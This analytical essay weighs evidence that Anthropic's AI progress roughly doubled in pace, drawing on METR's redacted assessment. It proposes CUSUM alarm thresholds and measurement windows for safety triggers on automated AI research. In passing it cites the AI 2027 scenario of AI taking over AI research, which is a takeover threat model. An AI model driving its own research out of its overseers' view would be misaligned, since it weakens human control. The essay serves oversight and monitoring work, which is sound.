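The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only part of the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it accounts for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models. Different assumptions about benchmark task difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that almost every variation METR tried still gave a ratio of around two. These findings can both be true if most ratios are close to two and a few are far from it.

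Whether one year of models is enough to establish a speed-up depends on the kind of noise in the scores. The new slope is about 29 points a year, so a ratio of 1.9 implies an old slope of about 15 and a difference of 14. The illustrative noise figures used earlier were eight releases a year and an error of 2 points in each. If the errors are independent, the difference between a 12-month slope and a 19-month slope has a standard error of about 2.5 points a year. The measured difference is more than five times that, so a year is long enough. If each error is instead a lasting shock, the standard error is about 7 points a year, and the measured difference is just under twice that, which is borderline. The evidence would be weaker still if someone had picked October 2025 because the chart bends there.

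METR had evidence beyond the scores, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of what the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

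### Three models the public hasn't seen

Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up rose during the autumn. According to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a figure of at least 1.5 times, and the one for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. METR's figure is higher than 1.7 because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

METR calls these Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that their training ended in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. They fill part of the gap that release delays leave at the end of every public chart. Including them makes a lasting change of slope look more plausible, whereas the scores of public models alone could show a one-off jump at Mythos Preview and an unchanged pace afterwards.

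The internal models aren't dramatically better than the public ones. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) notes that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than public models with the same dates. At 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress.

Adding unreleased models only to the recent period may raise the ratio a little. The only other unreleased model that The Indian Express mentions dates from 2022, so the baseline period seems to contain only released ones. If Anthropic also had stronger internal models in 2024 and 2025, adding them would raise the scores in both periods and might shrink the increase from 1.7 to 1.9. But 1.7 is already well inside METR's interval, so the conclusion doesn't depend on these three models alone.

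### Was the earlier pace unusually slow?

METR considers it possible that Anthropic's progress was unusually slow in the baseline period. That could fairly easily explain part of the acceleration. If Anthropic's ordinary pace was 20% higher than its baseline pace, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.6. To explain all of the acceleration, the baseline would have to be extremely slow, with the ordinary pace 90% higher.

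Anthropic's safety policy tries to address this problem by comparing the current pace of progress with two baselines, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). One is the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the other is the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. The second baseline prevents an ordinary pace from looking fast just because it follows a slow stretch. But it also creates a bias against finding a speedup, because the fastest stretch in a noisy record is partly luck.

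### A jump at Mythos

The data could also reflect a one-off jump at Mythos Preview, perhaps from an unusually large training run, along with a smaller change in slope. According to Rodriguez, Ord got a speed-up of about 1.4 times after allowing for such a jump.

dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. In another version, the slope changed only ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to leave time for researchers to benefit from the new model, and became 1.69 times as steep. An AI model drew these charts, and dprkay judged the fits by eye, so the second decimal place means little. dprkay's tentative conclusion is that the acceleration was about 1.5 times for much of 2026 and reached two only recently.

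The spring figures give another way to estimate the effect of a jump. Suppose all 5.8 points by which Mythos Preview exceeded the old line were a one-off gain, and that Anthropic hasn't rescaled the index since. The jump came about halfway through the year. If we compare only the first and last scores, it adds 5.8 points to the year's slope, which leaves 23 points a year, or 1.5 times the old pace. If we fit a line through evenly spaced models, a jump in the middle counts about one and a half times as much, which leaves about 20 points a year, or 1.3 times the old pace.

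These figures probably remove too much, because some of the 5.8 points could come from faster progress that had already begun. But there was little sign of faster progress before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's line through its records up to February 2026 included four months of the supposedly faster period and still rose by only 13.6 points a year.

A jump alone doesn't easily explain why later models kept pulling away from the old trend, and dprkay agrees that METR's evidence rules it out. Without the Mythos models, the line through recent Opus models rises even faster, at 34.8 points a year. That can't continue for long, because the Opus line would soon cross the Mythos line. dprkay suspects that Anthropic was partly catching up with its own best model by training smaller models on that model's output.

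METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. But dprkay thinks this may refer to the change of slope rather than the height of one model, which would still leave room for a jump.

According to Rodriguez, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris has a different reply to Ord. He argues that the test scores were the main evidence Anthropic left in the public version, but not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a reason to give the estimate more weight than the chart alone would justify, but outsiders can't tell how much more.

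A lasting pace of 29 points a year is about 8 points faster than Ord's estimate implies and 4 points faster than dprkay's. With eight releases a year and independent errors of 2 points, another eight months of models would be enough to distinguish METR's estimate from Ord's, and another 13 months to distinguish it from dprkay's. Both would take much longer if shocks carry over from one release to the next.

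### One company or the whole industry?

A company can double its pace by catching up with the industry's frontier, even if the frontier's own pace doesn't change. Suppose the frontier rises by 14 points in a year, and a company starts the year 10 points behind it and ends the year level. The company has gained 24 points, 1.7 times as many as the frontier. A chart of only one company's models, such as METR's chart of the AECI, can therefore show an acceleration when the industry's frontier is rising at a steady rate.

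On this reading, Anthropic's progress sped up after October 2025 in the same way that OpenAI's did in 2024 with its reasoning models. Each company's trend line steepens once, at a different date, but the frontier's steepens only at the earlier date.

Epoch AI's index fits this reading fairly well. From GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to mid-August 2026, its frontier rose by 12.2 points, or about 14 points a year. This matches the average since September 2024, so the index shows no second speed-up across the industry over those ten months. Naam agrees that Anthropic accelerated, but says that much of this came from catching up with the frontier. METR also found that the speed-up looks smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with other companies' models. According to Rodriguez, METR suggested that Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models less closely to the benchmarks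 than its rivals did.

Ten months is also a short period over which to measure the industry's frontier. A single new top score in September, 4 or 5 points above the previous one, would have raised the pace since GPT-5 Pro from 14 to about 18 points a year. Outsiders can't test Anthropic's internal models, so a speed-up mainly in those models would show up in the public index months later.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check whether catch-up explained METR's result. According to Rodriguez, Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result but ended up convinced by it. This is evidence against the strongest version of the argument, that Anthropic's acceleration is entirely catch-up.

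The two explanations imply different rates of progress once Anthropic leads. If Anthropic was only catching up, it should slow to roughly the industry's pace. If it instead keeps improving at 29 points a year, the industry's frontier has to steepen too. In spring 2026, Todd proposed a similar test for revenue, which had been growing about tenfold a year at Anthropic and three- to fourfold at OpenAI. The test was whether Anthropic would maintain its faster growth after overtaking OpenAI.

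### Well-specified tasks and ordinary work

All these scores come from tasks with clear instructions and easily checked answers. METR warns that this could exaggerate the acceleration, because AI companies may be improving faster at such tasks than at open-ended work. The scores could also understate the acceleration. METR notes that AECI growth has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, a point included in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the assessment's opening. In mathematics, for example, Rodriguez reports that progress on benchmarks hasn't sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

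Naam uses data from real work to address the question. In September 2026, OpenAI published how often its models succeeded each month, from January to July, at its researchers' tasks of different lengths. Google then published a similar chart for a single period, and in November OpenAI updated its figures with a longer series and a revised method.

Naam estimates that the task horizon at 80% success is about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he corrects for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as his OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as his Google figure. Part of this gap is unsurprising, since an expert in the particular field can be up to ten times faster than the people whose work METR measures.

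A gap between the horizons on real and benchmark tasks doesn't show that progress on real tasks is slower. If real tasks were always 33 times harder to complete than benchmark tasks of the same length, both horizons would double equally often. Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted, so the gap was widening.

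June to October is a very short window, in which a horizon that doubles every four months would double only once. With five monthly figures and independent errors, each figure would have to be accurate to within about 30% to distinguish that pace from no growth. A change in the mix of tasks could easily produce errors of that size. Researchers may give a better model harder work, in which case success at a given task length could stay flat while the model improves. They may also learn which tasks the model can handle and stop giving it the others, in which case success could rise while the model stays the same.

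The data also come from a different company, so they can't show whether Anthropic accelerated. They are much better evidence that benchmark horizons overstate how long a task AI can reliably complete in ordinary research. That conclusion depends on the measured level, which is so far below the benchmark horizons that monthly noise can't explain the gap.

### Did AI cause the speed-up?

METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to Anthropic's use of AI, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. If the pace of progress doubled, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra year's worth of progress made each year, and other causes for 0.2.

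The timing complicates this explanation. Rodriguez notes that the faster trend starts around the time when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. But research takes a long time to reach a finished model, so a tool that appeared in October 2025 could hardly have sped up work on that autumn's models. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. In its August risk report, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI caused the 2025 speed-up, and credited AI with helping the faster trend continue.

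Hiring is another possible cause of the acceleration. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, and spending also pays for staff and experiments, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

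In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into them.

Even an accurate twelvefold gain in personal productivity would speed up progress by much less, because researchers also need compute for their experiments. Todd estimated in spring that a 1.6-fold increase in researchers' productivity would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. If this relation follows a power law, its exponent is about 0.39:

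speed-up of progress = productivity gain^0.39

By this formula, a twelvefold gain would make progress 2.6 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take a sixfold gain. The formula extrapolates far from one rough estimate, but it is consistent with Anthropic's view that a fourfold gain would less than double progress.

Code output gives a less subjective measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to this figure, and under all of them coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Kwa assumed that each line of code was as useful and concise as before, and some colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion. By the formula above, doubling researchers' output would make progress only about 1.3 times as fast, so AI could explain the whole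 acceleration only if it had much more than doubled their output.

### Anthropic's changing answer

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold that is crossed when the pace of progress doubles, automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. The company's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's evaluators recalculated it from the report's private version and got 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

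The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. One year of scores gives an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which can support the claim that progress sped up but can't show whether the true value is above or below 2.

After METR's November assessment, Ajeya Cotra judged from the public report and the policy's wording that Anthropic had crossed the policy's threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project. Other readers changed their forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 and said he had been seriously wrong.

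Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and has stated its position in successive versions of its prospectus. On November 2, it wrote that it might "imminently meet" the threshold, and acknowledged that in the past it had noticed an acceleration only afterwards. On November 9, it published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model hadn't met the threshold. The next day, it wrote in the prospectus that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models.

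Anthropic's November 10 decision was therefore based partly on a forecast, and the prospectus doesn't specify the future models, the size of the expected acceleration or when it will happen. On November 5, McCandlish promised a report within weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace. The company had not published it by November 12.

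## Which window suits which decision?

Short windows give earlier warnings, but more of them are wrong. Anthropic declared its threshold met about 13 months after the date from which METR measured the faster pace. Whether that was too slow depends on how much harm each month of delay does and what the company would have lost by acting on a false alarm.

### An alarm for a doubled pace

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, makes this trade-off explicit. Statisticians developed it in the 1950s to help factories notice when a machine had drifted out of adjustment. It keeps a running tally instead of fitting a line to a fixed window:

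new tally = max(0, old tally + gain this quarter − expected gain − allowance)

The alarm goes off when the tally exceeds a chosen threshold. The tally can't fall below zero, so slow quarters don't build up a deficit that would hide a later speed-up.

Suppose an index normally gains 3.75 points a quarter, or 15 a year, and we want to detect a doubling to 7.5. The usual allowance is half the difference between the two rates, which is 1.875. A quarter then raises the tally only if the index gains more than 5.625 points, one and a half times the normal amount. Here is an invented run with a threshold of 4:

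| Quarter | True pace | Gain | Gain minus 5.625 | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | 2.5 | −3.125 | 0 |
| 2 | Normal | 7 | 1.375 | 1.375 |
| 3 | Normal | 1.75 | −3.875 | 0 |
| 4 | Doubled | 9 | 3.375 | 3.375 |
| 5 | Doubled | 5 | −0.625 | 2.75 |
| 6 | Doubled | 8.5 | 2.875 | 5.625 (alarm) |

The alarm comes nine months after the pace doubles. It would take just as long without noise, because three successive gains of exactly 7.5 points would raise the tally to 1.9, 3.75 and then 5.6.

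A lower threshold triggers an alarm sooner but causes more false alarms. The next table assumes two releases a quarter, each with a lasting random shock of 2 points, so a quarter's gain typically varies by about 2.8 points.

| Threshold | Average delay after a doubling | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 2.6 years |
| 4 | 8.5 months | 7 years |
| 6 | 12 months | 20 years |
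| 8 | 15 months | 54 years |

Raising the threshold by 2 points adds about three months of delay and makes false alarms nearly three times rarer. The best threshold also depends on how often the pace really doubles. If it doubles once every five years on average, a threshold of 2 is best when a false alarm does less harm than two months of delay. A threshold of 4 is best when a false alarm does as much harm as two to seven months of delay, and 6 is best when it does as much as seven to about 20 months.

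The alarm takes much longer to detect smaller changes. With a threshold of 4, it takes 20 months on average to detect a speed-up of 1.5 times. If the expected gain is set at 15 points a year but the normal pace is really 18, false alarms come about every four years instead of every seven.

Two episodes from 2026 show how close the result can be. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend line. If the company had been on that line a quarter earlier, the model would have raised the tally from zero to 3.9, just below the threshold. The frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index gained 11.4 points in the half-year to April 2026. The tally would have been near zero if that gain had been split evenly between two quarters, but it would have reached 5.8 and set off the alarm if the whole gain had come in one.

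### Windows for four uses

| Use | Window | Alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Safety trigger at one company | The latest 6 to 12 months, compared with a fixed earlier period of 18 to 24 months | 2 for cheap precautions, 4 for costly ones |
| Public statement that the pace has changed | 12 to 24 months since the suspected change, and at least as long before it | 6 to 8 |
| Projection several years ahead | 3 to 5 years, with a second projection from the latest 12 to 24 months | None |
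| Attribution to causes | 2 to 4 years, across several companies | None |

These ranges are judgments for an index about as noisy as the ECI. A more precise measure would allow shorter windows.

### A safety trigger at one company

If a company misses a real acceleration, its research may advance faster than its security and monitoring. A false alarm does much less harm, provided the first response is modest and easy to reverse. This favours a low threshold for precautions such as extra logging and outside review, and a higher one for delaying a model.

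Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a trigger of this kind. Under the version in force since July 8, the threshold for automated research is met if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if Anthropic can "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace of progress due to automation.

The policy defines a doubling as two years of baseline progress in one year. In its example, a company normally triples both its compute and its algorithmic efficiency each year, which multiplies effective compute by 9. Two years of that progress would multiply it by 81 (9 times 9). The definition suggests a one-year window, but because the policy says "expect", Anthropic can act before the year is over.

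The baseline has changed since February, when the policy referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. Readers could take this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant progress in overall capabilities. The current version replaces the fixed dates with the two baselines described earlier, and the fastest pace without significant help from AI must be measured over at least three model generations.

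But the policy doesn't define a generation. Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 came out within about five months, while Claude 2, 3 and 4 spanned 22 months. Random error inflates the fastest measured pace more when the periods are short. If the true pace is 15 points a year and a six-month slope has an error of 5.4 points a year, the fastest of three half-years will show 19.6 points a year on average. Doubling that pace would require 39 points a year, instead of the 30 needed to double the true pace. Fixed dates and a minimum length in months for each period would remove much of this problem.

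The July version also covers the case where AI only offsets a slowdown. If progress from other sources falls to half its old rate and AI doubles it again, the overall pace hasn't changed, so the threshold isn't met, even though half of all progress now depends on AI. Anthropic chose this rule because it wants the threshold to capture the start of self-reinforcing acceleration, and in this case the existing trend might just continue. The rule is sensible for a measure of acceleration, but a capability chart would show nothing unusual in such a company, so its managers would need to track AI's contribution separately.

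In May 2026, METR reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but considered the evidence inadequate. The staff survey was small, its answer options were coarse, and METR had found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one.

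METR also objected more broadly that the argument overlooked a large acceleration before AI could fully automate research. A company that watches only for full automation could miss this acceleration, which is the change it most needs to catch. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, much of the remaining evidence was private, including research tests and monitoring for acceleration. METR was persuaded that the risk was low partly by evidence from after the model's release, such as the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Such evidence comes too late to guide a decision about releasing the model.

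METR therefore recommended better surveys and more leading indicators, which are measures that change before benchmark scores do. One candidate is the share of research work that AI leads, which rose at Anthropic from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. "Leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human oversight. The share shows a change in how people work months before the resulting models appear, but it doesn't measure how much faster research goes. Anthropic also acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge work done by AI.

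Surveys are quick too, but their results depend on the question. When METR (2026) surveyed people about AI tools in May, the median reported gain was 3-fold for speed but only 1.4- to 2-fold for the value of their work. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and 2-fold for March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold for March 2027. METR sees tentative reasons to doubt the size of these gains. A company could still use a survey as an early warning if it kept the wording the same and tracked changes in the answers rather than their level.

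The dispute over Anthropic's August risk report shows the difficulty of making a decision depend on a single number. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of the acceleration factor just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public version's "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

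METR nevertheless agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It calls the policy's threshold an early warning, and an early warning should come while the danger is still low. With an estimate so close to 2, the company could have started the milder precautions before deciding whether it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's policy allows for this, since it suggests that earlier thresholds with milder measures might be sensible.

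Two alarm levels would probably have given Anthropic an earlier signal. Mythos Preview alone would have pushed the tally past 2 in spring 2026, and a doubling that began in October 2025 would on average push it past 4 by about the end of June. We make this comparison with hindsight, knowing that later models kept gaining quickly. Zinner reports that Anthropic says in its prospectus that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". That is a good reason to allow decisions based on expectations, but the company should then publish the forecast and the date by which new results would confirm or contradict it. METR couldn't publish the forecasts it saw because of Anthropic's redactions.

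How often a company reports also matters. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers the situation up to 30 days before publication, so a change just after that cutoff might not appear in a regular report for seven months. Anthropic's policy shortens this gap for the most serious cases by requiring an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

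### A public statement that the pace has changed

A researcher deciding whether to announce a change of pace usually loses less by waiting than a company that needs to protect its systems. A false announcement can mislead investors and governments, and may make people less likely to believe the next one. It makes sense to wait for at least a year of data after the suspected change, from more than one company and more than one kind of test.

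Epoch AI's April 2026 study met most of these conditions. It came out 19 months after the preview of o1, tested each curve on models that weren't used to fit it, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. A claim of acceleration in early 2025 would have rested on only a few reasoning models. But waiting meant that for more than a year there was no strong statistical answer to people who had declared that AI progress was over.

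When waiting would do harm, researchers can publish a probability instead of a firm conclusion. They can also state in advance which results would change their minds, as Todd did in spring 2026.

Claims of a slowdown need the same patience, particularly now. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and recently paused the general release of new frontier models. If the postponement delays the model's release by six weeks, it lowers the pace measured over six months by 23%, but over two years by only 6%. During a pause in releases, publicly measured capabilities could stop improving while the company's internal models keep getting better. Outsiders would then need evaluators with access to those models to find out whether progress had slowed.

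### A projection several years ahead

The window for a projection should be at least as long as the period being projected, because with a shorter window, errors in the estimated slope outweigh future shocks. A three-year projection therefore needs about three years of data. Going back more than five years usually adds models that are hard to compare with current ones. If the pace seems to have changed recently, a second projection from the last 12 to 24 months of data shows how much the projected date depends on whether the change lasts.

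A six-month window can support very different forecasts. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly nearly fully automates it by the end of that year. The published share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. If we take the starting value as 1%, a straight line gives 51% in February 2027, while an S-curve gives 92%. We can't determine from two observations which curve is right, and the last tasks to automate may be much harder than the first.

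For short-range forecasts, a recent window has sometimes done better than a long one. OpenAI's o3 had a task horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025. Projecting ten months ahead from there, the long-run doubling time of 207 days gives 4.9 hours for February 2026, while the 143-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for 2024 models gives 7.7 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours on the full set of tasks and about seven on METR's private ones, so the shorter window's forecast was closer on both measures. This is only one forecast, and o3 was already above the trend.

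Longer forecasts have missed in both directions. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and quickly becoming superhuman. When the group graded the scenario, it estimated real progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later at about 75%. At those rates, events that the scenario places a year away would take about 18 months and 16 months to arrive, respectively.

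The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from AI experts and skilled forecasters, found that its experts had made the opposite error and underestimated gains on benchmarks. Both results can be true, since progress can be faster than most experts expect and still slower than in *AI 2027*. Different parts of a forecast can also be wrong in different directions. METR found a doubled pace at Anthropic, which thezvi considers several months ahead of the scenario's timeline, even though the overall grades were below 100%.

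These records are too short to show which forecasting method works best, so there is reason to publish a range of dates and regularly check the forecast against measures chosen in advance. Those who can't wait for a better estimate, such as a government planning new safety rules, can prepare for the early end of the range and revise the plan every six months. Growth in compute and research spending is worth tracking in the meantime, because a slowdown in either could alter the trend before the change shows up in benchmark scores.

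### An attribution to causes

A longer window helps explain why the pace changed only if it includes periods when the possible causes changed separately. If a company hires more researchers, gets more compute and adopts coding agents in the same half-year, any of the three could explain the change.

A window of two to four years is reasonable, since attention and written-out reasoning each took almost three years to reach a frontier model after becoming widely known. Including several companies helps more than extending the window, because they adopt new methods and expand their staff at different times. But companies also copy one another, and the best-funded ones tend to get all the advantages at the same time.

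The standard of proof should depend on the decision. Anthropic's safety trigger requires only that automation "plausibly" explains a substantial part of a doubling. That standard is reasonable for a precaution but too weak to support a claim about what AI has contributed. METR's estimate that AI caused most of the recent acceleration is better supported because it draws on interviews and internal data, although the public can't check most of that evidence.

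Experiments can separate causes faster than trends can. A company could randomly assign similar research tasks to people with and without its newest model and compare the results after a few weeks. This would measure the effect on individual tasks, but the company would still have to work out how much the whole programme speeds up when those tasks are done faster.

Anthropic's new waiting period is probably too short to test the whole programme. On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, though he recommended 60 to 90 days. Suppose AI adds 11 index points a year to Anthropic's progress, roughly what METR's estimates imply. Even if researchers lost all help from AI during the wait, 14 days would reduce progress by only about 0.4 points, far too little to see when a typical score has an error of 2 points.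 A 90-day wait would reduce it by at most 2.7 points, and probably much less, because researchers could keep using the previous model.
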